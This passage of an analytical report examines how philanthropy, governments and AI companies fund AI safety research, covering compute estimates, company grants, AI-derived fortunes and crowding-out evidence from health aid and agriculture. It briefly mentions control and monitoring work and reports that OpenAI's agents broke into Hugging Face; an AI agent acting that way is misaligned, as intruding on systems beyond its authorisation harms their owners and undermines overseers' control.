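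Losing such people would hurt AISI's classified testing most, but Resolution's research does not need a government's powers. Resolution plans to combine mathematical theory with small and medium-sized experiments, using AI systems to speed up the reasoning. AISI can use any results Resolution publishes.

Resolution will also have resources that Irving would have struggled to get from a ministry. It expects to buy a lot of computing power, and it has a small budget for grants to other alignment researchers and for services shared across the field. These resources should increase the total amount of research. Coefficient Giving has said it wants its grantees in general to budget for more computing power and for salaries that can compete for the best people.

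The grant probably adds more to alignment research than it takes from the British state, while making it somewhat harder for AISI to keep senior scientists. This assumes that Irving would otherwise have stayed. If he would have left for an AI company instead, AISI would have lost its chief scientist anyway, and the government might have seen less of the resulting research. Ministers increased AISI's funding soon afterwards, so there is no sign so far that they treated Resolution as a replacement for it.

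### Comparing countries

If philanthropy deters public spending, governments should spend least where donors are most active, and the United States seems to fit this pattern. AISI's £60 million is worth about $80 million at the exchange rate Hürriyet Daily News used in October 2026, compared with $10 million for the American institute. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so Britain spends about 60 times as much on its institute as a share of its economy.

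That ratio shrinks quickly under a broader definition. Counting all $55 million of NIST's AI research and measurement reduces it to about 12. Adding the relevant part of NSF's much larger AI budget would reduce it further. American military and intelligence agencies may also study dangerous AI systems under headings unrelated to safety institutes.

Britain is also a poor example of a country without donors, because effective altruists were prominent in its early work on advanced AI. The same comparison could therefore support the view that donor funding leads to public spending, since the government that built the largest institute was surrounded by donor-funded experts.

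Canada and Australia are better comparisons because both have far less AI safety philanthropy than the United States. Both have set up AI safety institutes and contributed to the Alignment Project, so a government doesn't need a large domestic donor to take part. But both acted after ChatGPT's release and after Britain and the United States had created institutes they could copy. They may also have used research and experts that American donors had paid for.

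Comparing countries is a weak way to test whether philanthropy deters government funding, because the research crosses borders. An Australian minister can free-ride on research funded by Good Ventures as easily as an American official can. If donors deter every government equally, the countries will look alike even if the effect is large. Donors may also choose to work where officials are already interested, which would make philanthropy look more helpful than it is.

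The United States and Britain also differ in ways that could easily outweigh the effect of donors. Most of the leading AI companies are American, which gives the US government more to supervise but also gives the industry more influence over how much it is supervised. A British prime minister with a parliamentary majority can usually fund an institute without much opposition, while an American president has to persuade Congress. A more informative comparison would look at similar research topics within one country, some with large donors and some without, and check which received public funding first.

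## What AI companies paid for, and what led them to it

In 2023 the leading AI companies together probably spent less on safety research than Open Philanthropy did. By 2026 Anthropic alone was probably spending more than Coefficient Giving. Both comparisons rest on rough estimates because companies publish very little about their safety budgets.

### Estimating what companies spend

The 2023 estimate of about $32 million a year comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which multiplied the size of four companies' safety teams by about twice a typical salary. It assumed 5 to 20 people each at DeepMind and OpenAI, 10 to 40 at Anthropic, and 5 to 15 at the startup Conjecture. It also assumed that each person cost $300,000 to $600,000 a year, including taxes, offices and computing. Its range for the total was $19 million to $54 million.

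The doubling was a rule of thumb. Total spending was 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, and using Redwood's ratio would raise the estimate to about $53 million. The survey describes its figure as conservative, because a company like OpenAI probably spends much more on computing than a nonprofit.

Staff counts have since become a less useful guide to safety spending, because the safety team's share of Anthropic's workforce has probably fallen. The survey listed 164 employees at the company, and KQED reports that it now has 5,300. A company that sells to millions of customers needs many more salespeople and support staff. If the safety team had grown at the same rate as the company, it would have about 320 to 1,290 people and cost $190 million to $780 million a year.

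Computing power is a better guide, and Anthropic has begun to publish some figures on it. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing power in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. If half of that went on research and development and the rest on serving customers, safety work at 6% would have used about $1.2 billion of computing power a year.

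It is a guess that half of the $40 billion went to research and development. But even if the share was only 7%, safety work would have used about $170 million, more than the $157 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical research in 2025. Adding $1.2 billion to the expected philanthropic total for 2026 would reduce Coefficient Giving's share from 56% to 33%, even without counting Anthropic's researchers or any other company.

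The 6% figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post proposing that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power. It covers one week, which may not be typical, and Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. Some of that work presumably also makes its products better. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, which would make them easier to trust.

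Anthropic spent only $433 million on computing in 2023. On the same assumptions, safety work would have used about $13 million of that. A constant share of a rapidly growing budget would explain the roughly ninetyfold rise since then, without any change in the company's priorities. Anthropic's spending on safety research therefore seems to depend mostly on how much it can earn and raise from investors, and donors now have little influence over either.

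In July 2023, OpenAI promised a much larger share, committing 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superhuman AI. People familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that it never received the promised amount. A company's stated commitment is therefore weak evidence of what it spent.

In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company had also paused some of its training of advanced models. The 20% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 6% for safety work within research and development, because monitoring uses compute continuously as part of operations.

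### What safety research costs a company

Besides the money it spends on safety research, a company gives up whatever else it could have done with the same chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes AI more powerful. Extra chips for safety research have to come from one of the other two uses.

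Taking chips from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but customers wait longer for better AI. If the finished technology would be very valuable to customers, that delay loses more value than taking the chips from customers now, but if it would add little, taking them from capability research loses less.

In one simulation, Gan assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe if development went ahead at full speed. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduced it to 51%. When the assumed chance was 25%, the same policy reduced it to 14%. In either case, the company would lose sales while most of the benefit went to other people.

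Gan discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project to set minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. The rule would also apply to a company's rivals, which would remove one reason not to set that computing power aside. In the model, committing to a fixed share before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety research also makes AI more powerful.

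Anthropic has more freedom than most companies to spend beyond what its shareholders would choose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, explains that trustees with no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its directors. But Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, and sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic wrote the filing for investors, so it had a reason to sound like an ordinary company whatever it intends to do.

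### Topics that companies study and topics they leave

Research papers show what companies work on, but not how much they spend. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* counted 80 papers, which it found by searching the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and a public archive of papers whose first authors worked at those companies. It assigned each paper to one category based on its title and abstract, even when the paper covered several topics.

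Half of the papers were about training on human feedback or four smaller topics, including honesty (3 papers) and making models forget dangerous knowledge (2). The table covers the other half, along with two topics that had no papers, and gives an example of outside funding for each.

| Topic | Company papers, January 2022 to July 2024 | Example of outside funding |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 19 | Open Philanthropy's $2.6M grant to EleutherAI |
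| Robustness | 10 | NSF's programme with Open Philanthropy |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 9 | Open Philanthropy's support for Cybench and LAB-Bench |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 | ARIA, the British research agency |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Macroscopic Ventures |
| Controlling untrusted systems | 0 | Open Philanthropy's support for Redwood Research |

Outside funders have supported both topics that companies neglect and topics that companies study heavily. For example, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* invited proposals in 21 research directions in 2025. These included theoretical work on alignment that has little immediate commercial use. They also included attacks on models and ways of making models transparent, which are close to the robustness and interpretability work that accounted for 29 of the companies' papers.

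That overlap can be useful, since outsiders can check a company's claims about its own models, and university researchers can study interpretability without access to the largest models. But some of these grants probably paid for results that a company would have produced anyway. The study warns funders about such duplication and suggests that they also back approaches that differ from the companies' own.

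When donors fund a topic that companies avoid, the companies may be free-riding or they may be dividing the labour sensibly. A company that leaves control research to Redwood, for example, might spend the savings on its products, which would be free-riding, or on safety work that needs its own secret models. A list of published papers would look the same in both cases.

A company's total safety budget would help to show whether it is dividing the labour with a donor or the donor is crowding out its spending. Suppose a company plans to spend $100 million on safety research, including $10 million on control, and then drops the control work because a donor is funding it. If the company still spends $100 million on safety, it has moved the $10 million to other safety work. If it spends $90 million, the donor has crowded out $10 million. Regular reports of companies' safety spending could show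 which is happening, but one company's figures for a single week cannot.

The companies' later work on control is more informative. None of the papers up to July 2024 dealt with control, but by August 2026 OpenAI was accepting a 20% overhead to monitor its systems, and Anthropic was measuring how well it could oversee and interrupt its own AI agents. These are practical versions of the problem that Redwood had been studying with donors' money. Redwood's funding was growing, so if the companies had ignored control only because Redwood was working on it, they should have kept ignoring it.

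OpenAI announced its monitoring costs a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so the danger had already become a problem for its own business. Donors probably weren't the reason OpenAI wanted to respond, but they may have made the response faster or better by paying for the early research.

### Early money and trained people

In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit funded by donations. The grant gave Holden Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy was trying to influence how a leading laboratory behaved, and it expected more benefit from this partnership than from the extra research the money would buy.

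The grant probably mattered little to OpenAI's long-term finances. According to the funding survey, the company later received more than $11 billion in investment, over 350 times the size of the grant. The grant is also unlikely to explain RLHF, OpenAI's best-known early contribution to safety research, because the first paper came out in the same year. It is harder to judge whether the board seat led OpenAI to spend more on safety, since nobody can observe what the company would have decided without Karnofsky.

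Donors funded Anthropic by investing in it. Its first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million from a group that included Jaan Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which later became Macroscopic Ventures. Dustin Moskovitz was another early investor. Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues invested a further $580 million in 2022. These investors bought shares and could expect a profit, so their money was not a gift, though part of it paid for safety research.

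The two rounds make up about 0.5% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz. But early money matters more than its share suggests, because a company that can't pay its first researchers never reaches the later rounds. Anthropic's founders were well known from their work at OpenAI and might have found ordinary investors instead, but those investors might have been less willing to accept a company with a legal duty to the public and a board that independent trustees could come to control.

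Donors also paid to train some of the companies' staff. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all hired graduates of MATS, a mentoring programme that Coefficient Giving supports. Companies have little incentive to provide such training themselves, because a newly trained researcher can leave for a rival. Suppose a donor spends $50,000 training someone whom a company then employs on safety work at a cost of $600,000 a year. If the company would otherwise have left the job empty, the donor has drawn in twelve times its own spending in the first year, but if the company would have trained someone itself, the donor has only saved it $50,000.

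### The objection that donors sped up AI

Critics within the effective altruism movement make the more serious complaint that this help also sped up the development of dangerous AI. The donors gave OpenAI money and respectability when it was small. They then helped some of its former staff start a competitor, Anthropic, and the careers charity 80,000 Hours continued to recommend that talented engineers join it. In the critics' view, Anthropic has moved away from cautious research and towards selling its models to Amazon and the military.

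Anthropic's business plan gives this objection some force. Mowshowitz describes the core of the plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Many of the donors who supported its founding regard that kind of self-improvement as one of the most dangerous things a company could attempt.

Safety research can speed up AI development, as RLHF did by making chatbots more useful. According to the mapping study, there is no clear line between safety and capability research. A donor who funds another such technique may protect people from one danger while helping companies build more powerful systems sooner.

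The usual defence is that other companies would have built advanced AI anyway, so it is better for some of the leading companies to take the risks seriously. Google had the researchers and the money to continue without OpenAI or Anthropic. It is plausible that powerful AI would have arrived eventually either way, but the defence is weaker on timing, because additional competitors tend to hurry each other. AI safety philanthropy is about $1.8 billion a year, so if a dangerous system arrived a month earlier, about $150 million less of the work it funds would be done beforehand.

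If the objection is right, it also changes how to interpret public spending. ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, did more than any research grant to persuade governments to pay for AI safety. Donors who helped OpenAI may have led governments to spend that money sooner by hastening the danger. Economists would call this crowding in, though no donor would consider it a success.

### Grants from companies to outsiders

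Companies have also paid for outside research, though on a small scale. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million Frontier Model Forum fund, mainly for new ways to test models and attack them to find weaknesses. OpenAI's $10 million in grants that December went to research on interpretability and on how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

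Jaan Tallinn, former Google head Eric Schmidt and two foundations contributed to the Forum's fund, and Schmidt also partnered with OpenAI on its grants. So some of the money that companies appeared to be adding came from donors, and Tallinn may have given less elsewhere because he contributed to the fund.

The timing of the Forum's fund suggests that politics influenced it. The companies announced it a week before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, when they had good reason to show that they were acting voluntarily. OpenAI's later contribution of $7.5 million to the British government's Alignment Project also supported research and built goodwill with a government that might regulate the company.

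More recently, Anthropic launched a $5 million programme for independent research on how AI affects its users' wellbeing. This work is useful, but closer to product safety than to preventing a catastrophe. The programme, OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project and the two programmes of 2023 total $32.5 million over about three years, which is less than Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research in a single grant.

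Companies have less reason to fund outside researchers than to fund their own staff. Rivals can read whatever a university publishes, whereas an internal team can improve the company's products and keep its methods private. Funding outside criticism also risks bad publicity. These reasons could explain why company grants are small even if philanthropy has had no effect on them, but companies may also give less because they know that foundations already support these researchers.

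### Fortunes made from AI

Much larger sums may come from the companies' shares. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The table separates what people and companies have promised from what they had paid by then.

| Source | Size | What had happened by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI, worth about $130B | It had announced about $130M in grants by the middle of the year and planned to give $1B in 2026 to all causes |
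| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic, worth about $75B | Anthropic had promised the shares and was setting up the fund |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of their shares, worth about $112B | They had made a pledge with no published timetable |
| Anthropic's employees | Unknown | Some had donated shares, but many could not sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027 |

The OpenAI Foundation's announced grants came to about a thousandth of the value of its stake. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to move faster than earlier ones because they see the technology as both promising and dangerous. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, warned that giving away so much money is itself difficult. Coefficient Giving's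 shortage of grantmakers supports that view.

Even money that is donated may not go to AI safety. In July 2026, after hearing a podcast, people who work in AI gave $40 million to improve the lives of farm animals (Fore, 2026, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*). At least one of Anthropic's founders planned to give to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children. If the founders paid out their $112 billion over 20 years and gave a tenth of it to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, a little under a third of what philanthropists expected to spend on it in 2026.

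Anthropic's own fund may add even less to safety research. The journalist Bradley Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company intends to keep its AI safety and interpretability research in-house and use the fund for other kinds of giving. The main example was helping workers whose jobs AI affects, a problem to which Anthropic had already committed $200 million.

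### Company money or philanthropy

These sums count as company spending or philanthropy depending on who gives up the money and who decides how to use it. The founders' gifts are philanthropy because the founders are giving away their own wealth. Anthropic's fund is closer to company spending, because it reduces the other shareholders' stakes in the company and Anthropic will own the fund outright.

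Anthropic's fund will be a limited liability company, so unlike a nonprofit foundation, it won't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish its tax returns, according to eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). An ordinary private foundation in the United States must pay out roughly 5% a year, which would be $3.75 billion on $75 billion. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and to keep its shares out of political giving. But the fund could legally pay out nothing for years, and Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University pointed out that the company will keep control of the decisions.

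Gifts from employees can include company money. Anthropic used to match some early employees' donations at three to one, so an employee who chose to give away $1 million of shares could cause the company to give another $3 million. Weinberg describes the cost to other shareholders in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. Anthropic reported that cost to prospective investors as an expense.

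The OpenAI Foundation is harder to classify because it is a nonprofit that makes its own grants but also appoints the company's board. One of OpenAI's founders, Wojciech Zaremba, runs the foundation's programme on the risks of AI. If the foundation pays for safety research that OpenAI would otherwise have done itself, it may only be moving money within the same organisation. Paying for work that the company would never have supported, such as independent checks on OpenAI's models, adds to the field, but it leaves the checkers dependent on the company's owner for funding.

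### Funding that follows share prices

Berger estimated that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, assuming that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list on the stock market. This is why Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, sees budgets for scrutinising AI companies as tied to those companies' share prices.

Tying safety funding to AI share prices could be useful in a boom, because donors would have more to spend as companies were building more powerful systems. It would be harmful if an accident made prices fall. Suppose a fund holds $1 billion of AI shares and gives away 5% of their value each year. If a serious incident halves the share price, the fund's annual budget falls from $50 million to $25 million just when investigators have the most to do. The fund can protect itself by selling its shares early, but donors who expect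 AI companies to keep growing will be reluctant to sell.

The link also creates a conflict of interest, since a researcher who finds a serious flaw in a company's model could reduce the wealth of the donor paying for the work. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but if the nonprofit keeps the shares, the amount it can give away will still depend on Anthropic's value.

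Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. New donors make AI safety look less dependent on Good Ventures. But if a charity's grants came from the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and several of their employees, a fall in AI shares could still affect all of its funders at once.

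## What other fields show about foundations and public money

Foundations have funded medicine, farming and universities alongside governments for more than a century, so economists have many more cases to study in those fields than in AI safety. But most of their research is about whether government grants make private donors give less. The important question for AI safety is the reverse, whether private money makes governments or companies give less. *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, a review of this research by De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking, describes work on how other kinds of funders affect each other as rare.

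### Why the reverse effect is hard to measure

Suppose a country has ten research fields that each need $10 million. The government pays for eight, and donors, who look for neglected causes, pay for the other two. If the government never planned to fund those two, the donors displaced nothing. But a comparison of the ten fields would suggest complete crowding out, because the government spends nothing where donors are active. Open Philanthropy also looked for neglected causes, so a simple comparison of AI safety with other fields would be misleading in the same way.

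Estimates can also be biased in the other direction when one event raises both public and private funding. A hurricane, for example, makes both governments and private donors give more, which can hide any crowding out between them. The release of ChatGPT probably had the same effect on AI safety funding.

*Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) describes a 1998 study in which Payne compared government grants with private gifts to the same charities and at first found no crowding out. Payne then used each state's total government payments to individuals as an instrument, meaning something that changes one kind of funding without directly affecting the other. With the instrument, the estimate rose from zero to about 50 cents of lost donations for each dollar of grants.

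Measuring the reverse effect, of philanthropy on government spending, requires an instrument for philanthropy, such as an event that changes how much a foundation can give but not how much a government wants to spend. A rise in Facebook's share price might qualify, because it makes Good Ventures richer without making AI more dangerous. A rise in Anthropic's share price would not work, because the AI advances that enrich its shareholders also worry governments. Even with a good instrument, one large foundation and a few governments would provide very little data.

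### Charities, universities and public grants

Heutel (2012), in *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants*, used a large set of nonprofits' tax returns to test whether government grants affect private donations and whether donations affect grants. Government grants attracted private donations, especially to younger charities. This fits the idea that donors treat a grant as a sign of quality, since they know less about newer charities. Heutel found no evidence that private donations affected government grants.

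This is the most direct test of the question, and it somewhat supports the view that philanthropy makes little difference to public spending. But failing to find an effect doesn't prove that there is none. Nonprofits' tax returns also leave out some possible government responses, such as building a government institute, as Britain did, or deciding not to enter a field at all.

By contrast, De Wit and colleagues cite two studies of American higher education, from 1994 and 2012, in which private gifts to universities displaced government subsidies. The 2012 study argued that gifts let politicians move tax money to causes that would win them more votes. Unlike universities, which had large public subsidies, AI safety research had almost none for politicians to cut before 2023.

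Hundreds of estimates show that donors' reactions to government money can depend heavily on the setting, though they do not settle how governments react to donors. *Government support and charitable donations* (De Wit and Bekkers, 2017) combined earlier studies and found that private gifts fell as government support rose (crowding out) in about two-thirds of the estimates and increased (crowding in) in the rest. In laboratory experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced private gifts by 64 cents on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 58 to 70 cents. In data from outside the laboratory, it increased gifts by 6 cents on average. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* concludes that little evidence exists of crowding out.

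One reason for the gap is that people in an experiment know exactly what the "government" has contributed. The experimenter gives them a small sum, takes some of it as a tax for the shared good, and asks how much more they want to give. There are usually few other players. Ordinary donors give alongside many more people and know very little about the public funding a charity receives.

Like the participants in the laboratory, the main funders of AI safety are few, and a finance ministry can look up Coefficient Giving's grants. Crowding out could therefore be stronger among these funders than among households. However, the laboratory tax takes participants' own money, so they may feel that they have already contributed. Ministers have less reason to feel that way about a foundation's grant, because it costs the Treasury nothing.

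Andreoni and Payne found that charities cause much of the crowding out. They studied 8,062 American charities, mostly providers of social services, between 1985 and 2002. On average, an extra $1,000 in government grants reduced private donations by $727. Donors responded directly to the grant by giving $45 more, but the charities spent $137 less on fund-raising, which lost them $772 in donations.

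The charity still gained $410 overall, because it kept the grant and saved on fund-raising. The sample left out charities that never reported raising funds, so the result does not apply to every nonprofit. When other groups of charities were included, reduced fund-raising still explained at least 70% of the crowding out.

The same thing could happen when the first grant comes from a foundation. A laboratory that gets all the money it can use from Coefficient Giving has little reason to spend three months on an application to the National Science Foundation. Philanthropy would then reduce the laboratory's public funding, even though no official had decided to rely on donors. But if the agency gave the money to another safety researcher instead, total public spending on the field would stay the same. Measuring crowding out at one organisation can therefore overstate how much occurs across a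 field.

### Health aid

Aid to developing countries gives better evidence of how governments respond to outside money. In *Public financing of health in developing countries*, Lu, Schneider and colleagues (2010) studied 111 countries from 1995 to 2006. They estimated how much each government's health spending from its own revenue changed when donors gave an extra dollar of health aid, and found that the change depended on who received the aid.

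| Data and method | Aid to the government | Aid to non-governmental bodies |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund data | −$0.43 | +$0.58 |
| World Health Organization data | −$0.46 | +$0.69 |
| International Monetary Fund data, corrected | −$1.01 | +$1.36 |
| World Health Organization data, corrected | −$1.14 | +$1.72 |

The correction allows for budgets that adjust slowly, because a model that includes the previous year's spending tends to understate the full effect.

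The figures are negative because, when aid arrives in the health ministry's accounts, the finance ministry can move some of its own health money to schools, roads or the army. If it moves 43 cents for every dollar of aid, donors have to give about $1.75 to raise total government health spending by $1. At the highest estimate, the ministry moves more than the donors gave.

It is much harder to explain why aid to charities and other private bodies would make a government spend more, and Lu and colleagues found no mechanism. A charity's clinic might refer patients to public hospitals or show voters what better care looks like. Donors might also prefer to fund charities in countries where public health spending is about to grow anyway, in which case the aid did not cause the increase.

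The data were poor. More than a third of the World Health Organization's figures were missing and had to be estimated, and the two databases often disagreed. The researchers calculated each government's own spending by subtracting aid from its total health spending, so if a donor recorded a $1 million payment that never reached the government's books, the result would show a $1 million cut that had not happened. They chose a statistical method meant to reduce that problem, but they could not check the missing records.

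The figures cover aid from all kinds of donors, including rich governments and international funds, so they don't isolate the effect of foundations. The Gates Foundation, itself a large health donor, paid for the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

Critics accepted that displacement happened but disputed how general it was. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, found that as aid rose, domestic spending fell in some countries but stayed the same or increased in others. They had retracted an earlier critique of Lu and colleagues because of errors in their own statistics, so their country comparisons should be treated with some care. But they also cited a separate estimate that each dollar of aid displaced only 14 cents in low-income countries, and a study of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand in which governments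 increased their own HIV spending as donors increased theirs.

Batniji and Bendavid suggest that the design of the aid may explain some of these differences. Aid is easy to displace when it funds something a government already pays for, because the ministry can stop paying, and harder to displace when it extends a programme. They also point out that displaced aid isn't necessarily wasted, since the government may spend the freed money on clean water, which may save more lives than another clinic. Similarly, a government that saves money on AI safety because a foundation funds it might spend the savings on preventing pandemics.

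Some donors try to prevent displacement by requiring the government to pay a share. *Development partner influence on domestic health financing contributions in Senegal*, a case study, reports that several international health funds have such rules there. One donor described requiring the government to contribute at least 25% of the amount the donor gives. The officials interviewed still disagreed about whether aid had led the government to cut its health budget.

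Murray, Dieleman, Lu and colleagues replied to the critics in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (2013). They maintained that displacement was clear on average, but admitted that nobody knew whether governments restore their own spending when aid falls. A more recent study, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, again found that aid passing through government budgets displaced governments' own health spending.

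Apart from Open Philanthropy's contribution to the National Science Foundation's programme, AI safety donors have mostly funded nonprofits and universities, so the positive column of the table is the closer comparison. But it doesn't justify concluding that each dollar they give brings in a dollar of public money. Devi Sridhar and Ngaire Woods of Oxford University, quoted in the Mail & Guardian, worried that readers would draw crude lessons even about health, such as that donors should avoid governments and give to charities instead.

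### Lead gifts to households

Field experiments avoid the problem of donors choosing their causes, because the researchers decide at random who hears about a large gift. For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, List and Lucking-Reiley (2002) wrote to 3,000 households in Florida on behalf of a new environmental research centre at a university. They divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a $3,000 computer. They told each group that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the money, and promised half of the groups refunds if their campaign failed.

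| Seed money for each computer | Households that gave | Average raised from 500 households |
|---|---|---|
| $300 (10%) | 3.7% | $291 |
| $1,000 (33%) | 6.4% | $834 |
| $2,000 (67%) | 8.2% | $1,630 |

Raising the seed money from 10% to 67% of the goal brought in 5.6 times as much from the public. More households gave, and the average gift more than doubled. The refund promise raised contributions by about a fifth.

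An extra $1,700 of seed money for each computer produced the sixfold increase, which amounted to about $1,340 more from households, or 79 cents per extra dollar of seed money. This is strong crowding in, but a university that had to supply the seed money itself would have lost money by adding more.

The results fit only part of the theory that seed money helps by making an expensive project achievable. Under that theory, seed money should have mattered much less to households that were promised a refund, because the refund already protected them from paying for a project that failed, but it worked about as well for them. Households may instead have taken the seed money as a sign that the centre was good, or as a hint about how much to give.

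List and Lucking-Reiley expected the effect to reverse if the seed money came close to covering the whole cost, because people would see little need to give, but they did not test this. Their warning is relevant to AI safety, where one donor once provided most of the philanthropic money.

Who the donor is also affects how much other people give. *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* (Karlan and List, 2014) describes an experiment with TechnoServe, a charity that helps poor farmers and business owners. Letters to 61,483 households that had never given to the charity offered to add $2 to every dollar donated. Half of the letters said the money came from the Gates Foundation, and the other half did not name the donor. Naming the foundation raised the average donation per letter from 29 cents to 41 cents, and the households that received those letters also gave more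 over the following year.

The increase came from people who had previously given to poverty charities. Naming Gates had no detectable effect on other households. In a separate survey, 43% of donors to international poverty charities were familiar with the causes the foundation supported, compared with 28% of people who did not give to such charities. So naming a famous funder seems to persuade people who already know what that funder does.

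Karlan and List also compared the match with no match among 52,988 past TechnoServe donors. The offer raised donations from 15 cents to 28 cents per letter. Because the foundation offered two dollars for each dollar donated, it would have owed 56 cents per letter to bring in an extra 13 cents during the campaign. Later gifts added about 23 cents more, although that estimate was uncertain. Even counting those gifts, each dollar of the match brought in less from households than a dollar of seed money did in Florida.

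Household giving is weak evidence of how governments and companies behave. Someone asked by letter to give $30 to an unfamiliar charity will probably not investigate it, so a large donor's name is a useful shortcut. A ministry can ask its own scientists to assess a project. Unlike a household, it also has to defend its spending to a legislature, and it may want control of the project or access to secret results.

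A government also has a reason to wait that the Florida households did not have, because it can expect its decision to change what the Gates Foundation does. Companies differ even more from those households, since their own research also brings them private benefits.

### A takeover, a withdrawal and a shared field

The Green Revolution is probably the best-known case of public money following foundations. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government started a programme to breed better wheat and maize. In 1960 Rockefeller and the Ford Foundation helped set up the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, and Ford paid about $7 million for its buildings and equipment. New varieties from these programmes greatly increased harvests in Asia and Latin America.

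By the end of the 1960s, the growing network of institutes cost more to run than the two foundations were willing to pay. In 1971 the World Bank, United Nations agencies and a group of governments formed an organisation, now called CGIAR, to fund the institutes together. Its members gave about $20 million in 1972 and about $120 million in 1980, most of it public money. Governments thus paid to keep and expand institutes that the foundations had created, as we would expect if foundation money seeds public funding.

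Governments also had their own reasons to fund agricultural research. They feared famine as populations grew, and Western governments hoped better harvests would keep poor countries from turning to communism. They might well have paid for it without Rockefeller, though probably later and through different institutes.

Two features of the case would be hard to repeat in AI safety. First, a farmer can see within a season that a new kind of wheat yields more, but nobody may ever see the disaster that a successful safety technique prevents. Second, the foundations could truthfully say that they could not afford to pay for everything. Coefficient Giving would have trouble convincing a government of that, because it has had more money than its staff could give away.

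Nuclear security shows what can happen when a main donor leaves. The MacArthur Foundation had funded nuclear policy work since the 1980s and was the field's largest private funder. In 2021 it announced that it would stop because it had concluded that its recent programme was unlikely to achieve its main goals. It made about $30 million in final grants to help organisations adjust, and other philanthropists replaced only part of its funding.

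The American government was already spending about $2 billion a year on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and it had little reason to spend more when MacArthur left. Much of the foundation's money had gone to independent experts, some of whom criticised government policy, and a defence ministry would be unlikely to fund them instead. Government money was also unlikely to replace the grants to think tanks and community groups that Good Ventures dropped in 2024.

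MacArthur's withdrawal therefore suggests that public and private money can support the same field without one replacing the other. It doesn't show that governments would ignore the loss of research they need, or how a government would respond if a donor left before any public programme existed.

Governments were involved in gene editing throughout. CRISPR is a set of gene-editing tools that scientists developed from the immune systems of bacteria. *Funding CRISPR* (Fajardo-Ortiz, Hornbostel and colleagues, 2022) used the acknowledgements in scientific papers to identify who funded the research. Four American government agencies had supported about 7,900 papers and four philanthropic organisations about 700, with each paper counted once for every funder it named.

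Government agencies funded both the basic biology and the technology. Three of the four philanthropies, including the Gates Foundation, concentrated on the technology. The fourth, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, made grants that looked more like those of the US National Institutes of Health.

The pattern was similar in the most cited papers from the two leading groups of universities. At the University of California, where five of the 15 main funders were philanthropic, about half of the papers were on basic biology. At Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Broad Institute, 16 of the 28 main funders were philanthropic and only 13% of the papers were on basic biology. Donors may have preferred the second group because it already did more applied work, so this doesn't show that they changed what it studied.

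The funding of CRISPR research weakens the argument that only foundations will take early risks in science. The state paid for much of the uncertain early research, and foundations tended to join where applications were in sight. Fajardo-Ortiz and colleagues worry that this lets donors steer work that taxpayers mostly fund. But the acknowledgements in papers don't record how much each funder gave or who persuaded whom, so they can't show whether foundation money raised or lowered public spending.

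### What carries over to AI safety

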